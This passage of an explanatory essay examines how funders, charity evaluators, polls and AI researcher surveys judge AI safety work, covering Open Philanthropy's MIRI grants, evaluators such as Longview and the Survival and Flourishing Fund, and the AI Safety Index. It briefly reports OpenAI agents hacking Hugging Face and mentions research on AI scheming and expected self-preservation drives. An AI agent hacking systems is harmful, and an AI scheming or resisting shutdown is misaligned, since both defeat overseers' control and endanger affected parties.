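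This change is hard to attribute to one judgement, because the experts' silence had made him doubt the danger, the research and the institute. When he reinterpreted that silence, his opinion of all three improved. His view of the danger's severity probably changed most, since he reports that by early 2015 he had come to believe the alignment problem was a real risk.

Developments in machine learning also made him less hopeful about tools. He now thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions, might produce a useful agent much more easily than a useful tool. He had also expected a tool to show its reasoning, but deep learning makes that very hard. These changes made AI look more dangerous and weakened his complaint that MIRI had been wrong to concentrate on agents.

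His timelines shortened during 2015, after he had accepted that the risk was real. The shorter timelines made the cause more attractive to him but did not start his reversal. He had also worried that *Superintelligence* and a donation from Elon Musk might have attracted so much attention that the field no longer needed his money.

Karnofsky's opinion of MIRI also improved. It was better run and more focused, and he had become less insistent that projects have feedback to guide them. When GiveWell studied the history of philanthropy, he found more successes than he expected among projects with little feedback. A January 2014 conversation, which MIRI published as *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), helped persuade him that its staff did not rely on tiny probabilities, because they generally thought they could argue for a chance of at least 1% or 10%.

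These reasons come from Karnofsky's own account. One reader in 2012 suspected that his real motive was to keep effective giving from being associated with predictions of doom. In his 2016 account, Karnofsky considers motives of this kind and says they didn't feel like the explanation. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who had close ties to the effective altruism movement, and thought his changing social circle had played a minor part. The order of the grants is better evidence than his memory. Open Philanthropy helped fund a set of AI safety research projects through the Future of Life Institute in 2015 but did not fund MIRI until the following year, because Karnofsky still had doubts about MIRI after his doubts about the cause had gone.

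### The 2016 grant

By then Open Philanthropy considered AI risk an outstanding cause, so its decision about MIRI depended mostly on the organisation and its research. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially good. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what extra employees might add. Four of the results concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to prove. The fifth concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

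The four technical advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

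The evaluation covered how relevant MIRI's agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, especially if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, with the paper on self-reasoning programs as the main exception. Together, the four papers, which had seven authors between them, were about what the reviewers would expect from an intelligent graduate student working for one to three years without a supervisor.

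MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. That prediction suited MIRI, but it may also have been true. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand its value better than they did.

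It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the quality of the papers:

- It might be wrong about the research, and few other funders would support it.
- MIRI could bring more people into the field, and its unusual pessimism might help them notice how standard methods could fail.
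- MIRI had been writing about alignment in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else was.
- Some of its staff had begun work on machine learning, which might turn out better.
- Its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review.

Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's undiplomatic style, which it thought had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It believed it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure to signal its attitude accurately.

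The doubt about progress concerns competence, but the doubt about relevance could be about either competence or tractability. For someone choosing between lines of research, it is about tractability, because an agenda that wouldn't help much even if experts pursued it is a poor prospect. However, Open Philanthropy thought other research could reduce the risk, so it could also fault MIRI's competence in choosing problems.

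### The grants of 2017 and 2019

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Of the five results from 2016, it was the only one that no earlier outside reviewer had seen, because MIRI had not yet written it up. The new reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

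On balance, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after hearing from its advisers. But it now had more confidence that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because the approach was so different from other work on AI safety. The review raised its opinion of MIRI's technical ability, and so of MIRI's competence, and perhaps also of what this line of research could achieve. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. This last reason concerns the funder's reputation rather than urgency, tractability or competence.

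Open Philanthropy made its next grant to MIRI in February 2019 and added to it that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the arguments for and against MIRI were basically the same as before. This time a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, so we can't say which consideration decided it. Open Philanthropy gave a further $7,703,750 in 2020, the year Soares wrote that MIRI's newer research programme had largely failed.

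## How do funders and charity evaluators judge AI safety organisations today?

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* estimates that the funder's grants to proven health programmes have saved more than 100,000 lives. Researchers can make such estimates because they can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that didn't. They can't measure the effect of funding an AI safety institute this way, because there is no second world in which the institute went unfunded.

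Suppose a safety group cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, which would be an enormous achievement. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 90% to 95%, making it only 1.06 times as likely as if the group had done nothing. The absence of a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the group had helped. A typical grant has a far smaller effect.

Townsend (2023) notes in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a particular grant does good or harm. *GiveWell for AI Safety*, an attempt to plan a charity evaluator for the field, mentions long feedback loops and high downside risks among the difficulties.

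### What evaluators check instead

Funders ask specialists about research they can't assess themselves, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, consulted two independent specialists about one technical grant and spoke to the project's previous funder. Townsend reviewed the file for Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities and funds to donors. Townsend found the reasoning clear, with no obvious gaps, but had to take most of the key premises on trust. A donor who relies on such a review is therefore trusting Longview's choice of specialists.

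Judging organisations by their track record favours those that already exist. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, offered general support to established organisations with a proven record of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Nobody can directly observe a fall in these risks, so the record has to consist of things like papers, meetings and laws. Forecasts make such a record a little easier to check. Longview sometimes writes down what it expects a grantee to achieve, and when Townsend compared one old set of forecasts with public information, the grantee had done at least as well as Longview predicted. But Longview said it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant.

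Evaluators also judge the people in an organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz's yearly guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, gives its highest confidence rating to the AI Futures Project, partly because Daniel Kokotajlo gave up what looked like most of his wealth when he left OpenAI to keep his right to speak about the company. This is good evidence of his integrity, but weaker evidence that his forecasts are right. Evaluators can also collect praise easily. In one older Longview investigation, Townsend found only positive comments on the staff's records and thought this a little one-sided.

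A theory of change is a plan that sets out the steps by which a project is supposed to reduce the risk. Longview's staff write down these steps, the case against the grant and the results they hope for. In the technical grant, they also made part of the money depend on the project's first-year performance, which gave Longview a chance to notice if the plan was wrong before paying the full amount.

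An organisation can pass all these tests and still not need a donation. Mowshowitz lists the AI Futures Project's funding need as "None Right Now", because private donors and a recent grant had covered its costs for some time. His top choice was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone costs about $3 million a year to run, and he thinks it could put more than ten times that amount to good use. He discloses long-standing ties to everyone involved and a seat on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation.

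Donors who can't check any of this can choose a fund manager they trust. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million. When its managers decided to step back in August 2026, they closed it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they didn't pass the name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". The new team therefore runs a separate fund, the Transformative AI Fund, and has to earn its own reputation.

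It may take a while to judge the Transformative AI Fund by its results. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, most of the fund's grants will return little or nothing, and a few great successes will have to justify the rest. If one well-chosen grant in 20 is a great success, a good manager still has a 36% chance of having none after the first 20, in which case their record would look the same as a bad manager's.

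Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* calls pooled funds with specialist managers generally the best way to support work on catastrophic risks, because the field changes quickly and impact is hard to measure. Mowshowitz is warier of handing decisions to large institutions. He thinks the best opportunities that everyone can see have probably found funders already, so visible ones still seeking money may be those that others examined and rejected. He advises donors to support good people whom they know and big funders don't. The Transformative AI Fund's managers also think that the easiest projects to find need money least, but they conclude that most donors should pay someone to search. Mowshowitz's advice suits donors who work in the field, since those outside it probably don't know anyone to fund.

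### Six evaluators and what they settle in advance

Giving What We Can chose three broad causes (global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks), then evaluated two grantmakers or charity evaluators in each, spending about ten researcher-days on each evaluation, including planning. For catastrophic risks, it looked at the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023. Townsend found no good reason to prefer either fund for the next dollar, so Giving What We Can split its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them.

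The arrangement has since broken down because both funds are closing. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* had listed them among the next that Giving What We Can would re-examine. Longview Philanthropy explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it is closing the second fund because a public fund takes sustained attention and it thinks it does more good by advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million, with contributions from over 2,000 people.

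For 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, and only a nuclear weapons fund was ready for evaluation. It postponed evaluating the others until early 2027, when the Transformative AI Fund should have a track record to examine, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Until then, small donors have no fund making AI safety grants that Giving What We Can has evaluated and still recommends. It lists some options without recommending them, including Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which it had hoped to evaluate in 2024.

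Coefficient Giving publishes criteria for its AI governance grants. It considers theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale, and weighs them "holistically", without a points formula.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most mathematical method. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who defended the Singularity Institute to Karnofsky in 2011. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators each estimated what every further dollar would be worth to each applicant. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a small institute's first $100,000, which would pay for a second researcher, and 2 points to its next $100,000. A larger group gets 5 points for each $100,000. The best use of $200,000 is then to give $100,000 to each. Tallinn similarly estimates how much to rely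 on each evaluator, software combines all the estimates, and he can adjust the result. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, well above the planned $10 million to $20 million.

The evaluators sat on three panels, and their recommendations show how widely informed people can disagree about one organisation. The main panel recommended $12,000 for a research group called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, the panel on freedom recommended $1,002,000, and the panel on fairness recommended nothing. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because an applicant that one panel has funded needs less from the others.

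Mowshowitz, who was on the freedom panel, tells readers of his guide to use their own judgment rather than copy his priorities, and to fund only people they think are advancing good changes effectively, especially in AI policy.

The table shows which of the three judgements each evaluator makes before looking at an organisation.

| Evaluator | Settled in advance | Tested for each organisation |
|---|---|---|
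| Coefficient Giving | Urgency, and that some research and policy work is tractable | Competence, and the tractability of the particular plan |
| Giving What We Can | That catastrophic risks are a promising cause; donors weigh urgency themselves | Competence of other evaluators and grantmakers |
| Founders Pledge | That catastrophic risks deserve a fund | Left to the fund's managers |
| Longview Philanthropy | That AI and nuclear weapons each deserve a programme | Competence, the tractability of the plan, and whether someone else would pay |
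| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Broad aims and a budget | Potentially all three, combined in the value of the next dollar |
| Mowshowitz | Urgency; readers choose which approaches they find tractable | Competence and room for more funding |

These evaluators mostly compare organisations for people who already want to fund AI safety work, so they offer little help to someone who expects dangerous AI in 2100. Their timelines can still affect which applicants succeed, because evaluators who expect dangerous AI soon will rate slow research lower.

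### What refusals reveal

None of the six publishes a count of its refusals by reason, so we can't say what share were about the applicant rather than the cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the applicants it recommended. Mowshowitz leaves out organisations he considers poor choices without comment. In the discussion under *Stop donating to AI safety research*, one participant says that most reasoning about grants happens in private. Few refusals of AI safety groups can be about the cause, because these funders have already accepted it, but there are several other possible reasons for refusing a group.

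In June 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the rejections it had received from funders. Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons concerned competence. It had told the Center that it thought highly of its policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and that its lobbying record, though better than expected, was not strong enough. Its other reasons would have applied even to a better-run lobbying group. It said that it had an especially high bar for such groups, because donations to them receive worse tax treatment, and that there were now more good advocacy groups than donors could fund. Longview said only that its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities it knew of. The Center ran out of money and stopped operating.

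The Center's director replied that the letters contained no scores or benchmarks. He still didn't know how many meetings with officials or edits to bills the funders had wanted for about $2 million. If he had known, he might have turned the work down in 2023. He asked funders to publish scoring rules like those he had used for homelessness grants, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. One grantmaker feared that groups would respond by arranging hundreds of useless meetings.

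The grantmaker has a point, since an apartment houses someone, while a meeting may achieve nothing. Funders couldn't use scoring rules to measure how much an advocacy group had reduced the risk of catastrophe. But the Center could have learned from them which doubts it needed to answer, and outsiders could use them to check whether funders were applying the same standard to research groups.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried instead that the Center was blurring the line between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone. The Center pointed to three recent articles that openly discussed extinction. Whether its broader message was a mistake depends on how political change happens. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports two views on this. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would lose sight of extinction and squander the field's credibility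 as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Congress will ignore the field unless it allies with people worried about jobs, surveillance and children. A funder who agrees with Leicht could therefore see a leaflet about unreliable chatbots as incompetent, while one who agrees with McCoy could think it skilful. An apparent judgement of the organisation may then be a judgement about which approach is tractable.

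Longview has been criticised too. Townsend found that it had no clear measure of how much good each grant did and no fixed bar for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund had both. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. Longview replied that it made few enough grants to rank them against each other, and that maintaining a formal measure would take time away from finding and investigating grants. Townsend was persuaded, and on balance thought the Fund had more room to improve its processes than Longview.

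### Grading the AI companies

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do much of the safety research themselves. No charity evaluator covers that work, although it affects how much charities can add and whether a graduate should take a job at one of the companies. The nearest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year and now covers nine companies. The institute hopes public comparison will counter any competitive pressure on companies to neglect safety.

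According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies for the July edition on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and news reports, and on a survey that five companies completed. Grades run from A (4 points) to F (0 points).

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ on the index. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs. The companies did worst on existential safety, though they received some credit for studying models' inner workings, monitoring their written reasoning and planning for a loss of control.

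The three companies with Fs were among the four that did not answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. Information sharing was one of the six categories in the previous edition, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Not responding can therefore lower a grade directly, as well as hide good work. It doesn't guarantee an F, since the fourth company, Alibaba, avoided one.

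eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use, because they combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. OpenAI received the second-best score in the same month that its agents hacked Hugging Face. The index is useful for comparing what companies promise and publish, and much less useful for predicting accidents. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so a company with a low grade might question its choice of indicators, even though outside reviewers assign the grades.

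The companies' published research is also a biased sample of their work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there, also anonymous, said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If they are right, a company's papers will make its safety record look better than it is.

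### A field that reviews its own work

The same article argues that charities and independent researchers are also too close to the people who judge them. A founder and several researchers at METR, which tests AI companies' models, came from those companies, and METR has also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners at another safety group or at an AI company. Transformer is also part of this network, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

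The evaluators have similar ties. Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund that Townsend assessed and had written the fund's public reports. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was an evaluator in the round that recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, though all but $46,000 of that came from a panel he wasn't on. The Long-Term Future Fund is distributing much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that one of the fund's managers founded. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of the announcement replied that the choice of recipients is a more important conflict, since many will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

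Personal ties don't make a judgement wrong, and in a small field the people who know most about an organisation have often worked with it. The greater danger is that everyone shares the same mistake. One group of critics compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language studies from about 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' signs. The critics noted that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed very powerful AI could arrive soon. Academics who study language processing have complained that newcomers from AI safety ignore their journals and conferences and so reinvent existing methods.

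People inside the field share some of these concerns. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the movement's mistakes, they most often mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments and being too insular. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, an organisation that several interviewees criticised.

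The usual defence is that academic review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". A warning about a model is of little use once the developer has replaced that model. Review in computer science is also often poor, because it is unpaid and difficult, and some overworked academics have ChatGPT write their reviews. Machine learning researchers outside the safety field post their papers online before review for the same reasons.

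This is a good argument for publishing before review but a weaker one for skipping review, because a funder could pay outside specialists to examine a paper after its release without delaying anyone. One such review helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI more money. These reviews would be most useful before a funder renews a grant, when it has results to examine and can still change its mind.

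## What reasons do the public and AI researchers give?

Most funders of AI safety groups already accept that the risk deserves attention. Survey researchers can ask people who disagree for their reasons, but most pollsters only ask how worried people are.

### Americans who rejected the statement on extinction

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, showed 1,101 American adults the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with pandemics and nuclear war. It asked them whether they agreed and to explain why briefly in their own words. About 31% (342 people) disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations into themes.

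One researcher coded the answers, and a second reviewed and coded them again. An answer could count towards several themes, but only if the respondent stated them explicitly. "AI is nothing to worry about", for example, did not count as denying extinction. The percentages therefore show how many people mentioned a reason, though more may have held it. The table matches each theme to the judgement it most resembles.

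| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Closest judgement | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None of the three: a preference for another cause | Urgency or severity, if other threats seem sooner or worse |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Severity | Little doubt |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Urgency | Severity, if the person thinks AI will never be capable enough |
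| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | Severity | Tractability, if control depends on regulation |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | None of the three | Severity, if AI would help people survive |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | Severity | Urgency, if it might become capable later |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Severity | Distrust of the people giving the warning |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Severity | Little doubt |

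The most common theme, that other priorities matter more, is also the hardest to interpret. Many people objected to the comparison in the statement. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone who holds this view about severity might still support AI risk work. Others thought climate change would kill people long before AI could, which is closer to an objection about urgency. 7.9% both named other priorities and said that AI was not a threat yet, and they make up more than a third of everyone who said "not yet".

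Doubts about urgency are clearest in the "not yet" answers, though the people who gave them had very different expectations. One saw no threat of extinction within the next century, while another thought concern might be justified in a few years. Someone who couldn't get Siri to take dictation concluded that dangerous AI wasn't close. Another person had written a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed since then.

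Rethink Priorities noticed that many people reasoned that because current AI is harmless, nobody needs to worry about it now. This follows only if people will have enough time to respond once the danger is visible. Hanson argued at length that they will, but few respondents mentioned it.

Doubts about severity were at least as common as doubts about urgency. The themes closest to severity add up to 40.7%, but some people mentioned more than one, so the share of people who mentioned at least one is between 23.4% and 40.7%.

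Tractability and competence hardly appear, largely because of how the study was designed. The statement contains no organisation's name and no request for money, so respondents had no reason to complain about missed deadlines or weak research. They could have said that the risk is impossible to reduce, but too few did for it to become a theme. People with such doubts may also have agreed with the statement, and Rethink Priorities did not code the comments of those who agreed. Someone who dreads AI and thinks nothing will help could easily agree that the risk should be a priority, as could someone who distrusts a particular institute.

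The percentages are rough because Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, a website where anyone can sign up to take surveys, and did not weight the answers to match the population. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an example of how opt-in samples can mislead. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Rethink Priorities did weight an earlier survey, from which it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed.

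Rethink Priorities also warns that people may have invented their reasons after forming their opinion, or may have other reasons that would keep them opposed even if someone answered the ones they gave. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about his critics.

Younger people were more likely to name other priorities (43.3% of those below the median age, compared with 27.8% of those above it). Rethink Priorities found this while looking for differences among many groups, so it needs confirming in a larger sample. If younger people care more about climate change, which many of these answers mentioned, that could explain the difference.

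A British survey suggests that AI doesn't come to mind for most people when they think about extinction. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After weighting, it estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. When the polling company YouGov gave people a list of threats to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI or robots. Some people may find the idea plausible only when somebody suggests it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up themselves.

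### Worry and distrust in autumn 2026

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened in recent years. Roser compared five surveys of randomly recruited people and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

Most Americans also say they worry about extinction from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25% were not. Expressing concern is a weaker position than calling extinction from AI a global priority, because someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger can still be somewhat concerned about AI.

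The public worries more about misuse of AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone more concerned about misuse might rather fund defences against engineered viruses than alignment research.

Support for slowing AI development is broad. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from the same month, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

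Both pollsters asked about trust, which involves judgements of both competence and honesty. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans more. Only 9% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed independent standards, though doubts about politicians' ability to handle AI could be a reason to oppose regulation. Many people may want outside standards because they distrust the companies, and the word "independent" may have reassured those who distrust politicians.

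These questions were about politicians and company leaders, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks of charities and research institutes. They also didn't cover why people are or aren't worried. Quinnipiac did ask for reasons in March 2026, but about AI data centres. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% opposed one in their own community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. A pollster could ask people who oppose spending on AI safety the same follow-up question.

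Forecasts of AI progress don't easily explain one change in the polls. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both groups had seen the same chatbots improve, so if shorter timelines were the main cause, we would expect concern to have risen among conservatives too, unless they follow AI news much less closely. Each group's views of the AI companies and the government in power may have mattered more.

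### What AI researchers think of the objections

Some members of the public dismissed the danger because they thought a computer can do only what somebody programs it to do. People who build AI systems are less likely to make that mistake, so their objections are a better test of the case for AI risk work. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind their disagreement. ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

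Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. About ten were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

Field used the language model Claude to extract common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then turned the main ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For seven of the statements, the table gives the overall share of respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

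| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
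| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first statement measures urgency well because respondents had to judge whether AGI's distance is a reason not to worry, rather than give a date. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and wants to prepare now would disagree with it. 42% agreed with it and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% of the sample agreed with both. These respondents doubted that AGI was urgent without dismissing the whole subject, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

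Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals, that we can switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are mostly disagreements about severity. Field's map of the strongest correlations doesn't include the statement that AGI is too far away, although Field describes it as closely related to other beliefs.

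The beliefs within each cluster are less closely related than the cluster names suggest. Field linked two beliefs on the map if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters.

Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. "Instrumental convergence" is the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to gain power. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

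The reverse could also be true, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field's experiment is a slightly better test. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages contained warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Respondents' opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the passages. But a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment. Forecasters and AI experts in another study argued for eight weeks, so they had far more time to change their minds.

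None of Field's nine statements is about whether anyone can solve alignment or whether safety organisations are competent. The closest is that safety work wastes time. Few people agreed with it, and industry researchers rejected it more firmly than the other two groups did.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson, has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts four times since 2016. It sent its October 2023 survey to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part.

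Together, the surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents, asked when machines could do every occupation, gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions sound as if they should have similar answers, yet the 50% dates are 69 years apart. A researcher who seems to think the danger is far off may therefore have been answering a differently worded question. AI Impacts also reports that the dates had moved one to five decades closer since the previous survey, only 14 months earlier.

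Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks of AI deserved higher priority than it had, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment. Most respondents considered it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers fit several reasons for declining to support AI risk work. A person might think the work is premature, either because the risk is not urgent or because early research can achieve little. Another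 might think the problem is so hard that a year's work would make little difference. Respondents who wanted more safety research might also have thought somebody else should do it.

To find out which belief predicts support, we would need to compare the answers of people who disagree about timelines, severity or difficulty. AI Impacts has published one useful comparison, which groups respondents by how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5% both in the whole sample and among those who had thought little or very little about that impact.

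This makes Field's explanation less convincing. If researchers dismiss the danger because they haven't encountered the arguments, those who have thought least about the subject should give lower estimates. The two results can both be true, because knowing technical terms is different from having thought about the subject, and groups with the same median can still differ among their most and least worried members. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation when people who barely remember discussing the subject still give a 5% chance of catastrophe.

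AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, said the results were coming soon. The 2023 answers predate most of the progress that shortened other forecasters' timelines, so they are better evidence of how researchers reason than of when they now expect AGI.

### Wording, respondents and funders

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects complaints about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who expect doom. In some, respondents had to assume that somebody will build a machine able to beat people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it. He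 objected that the questions mentioned extinction without describing how it would happen, and thought such vague scenarios distract from harms AI is already causing.

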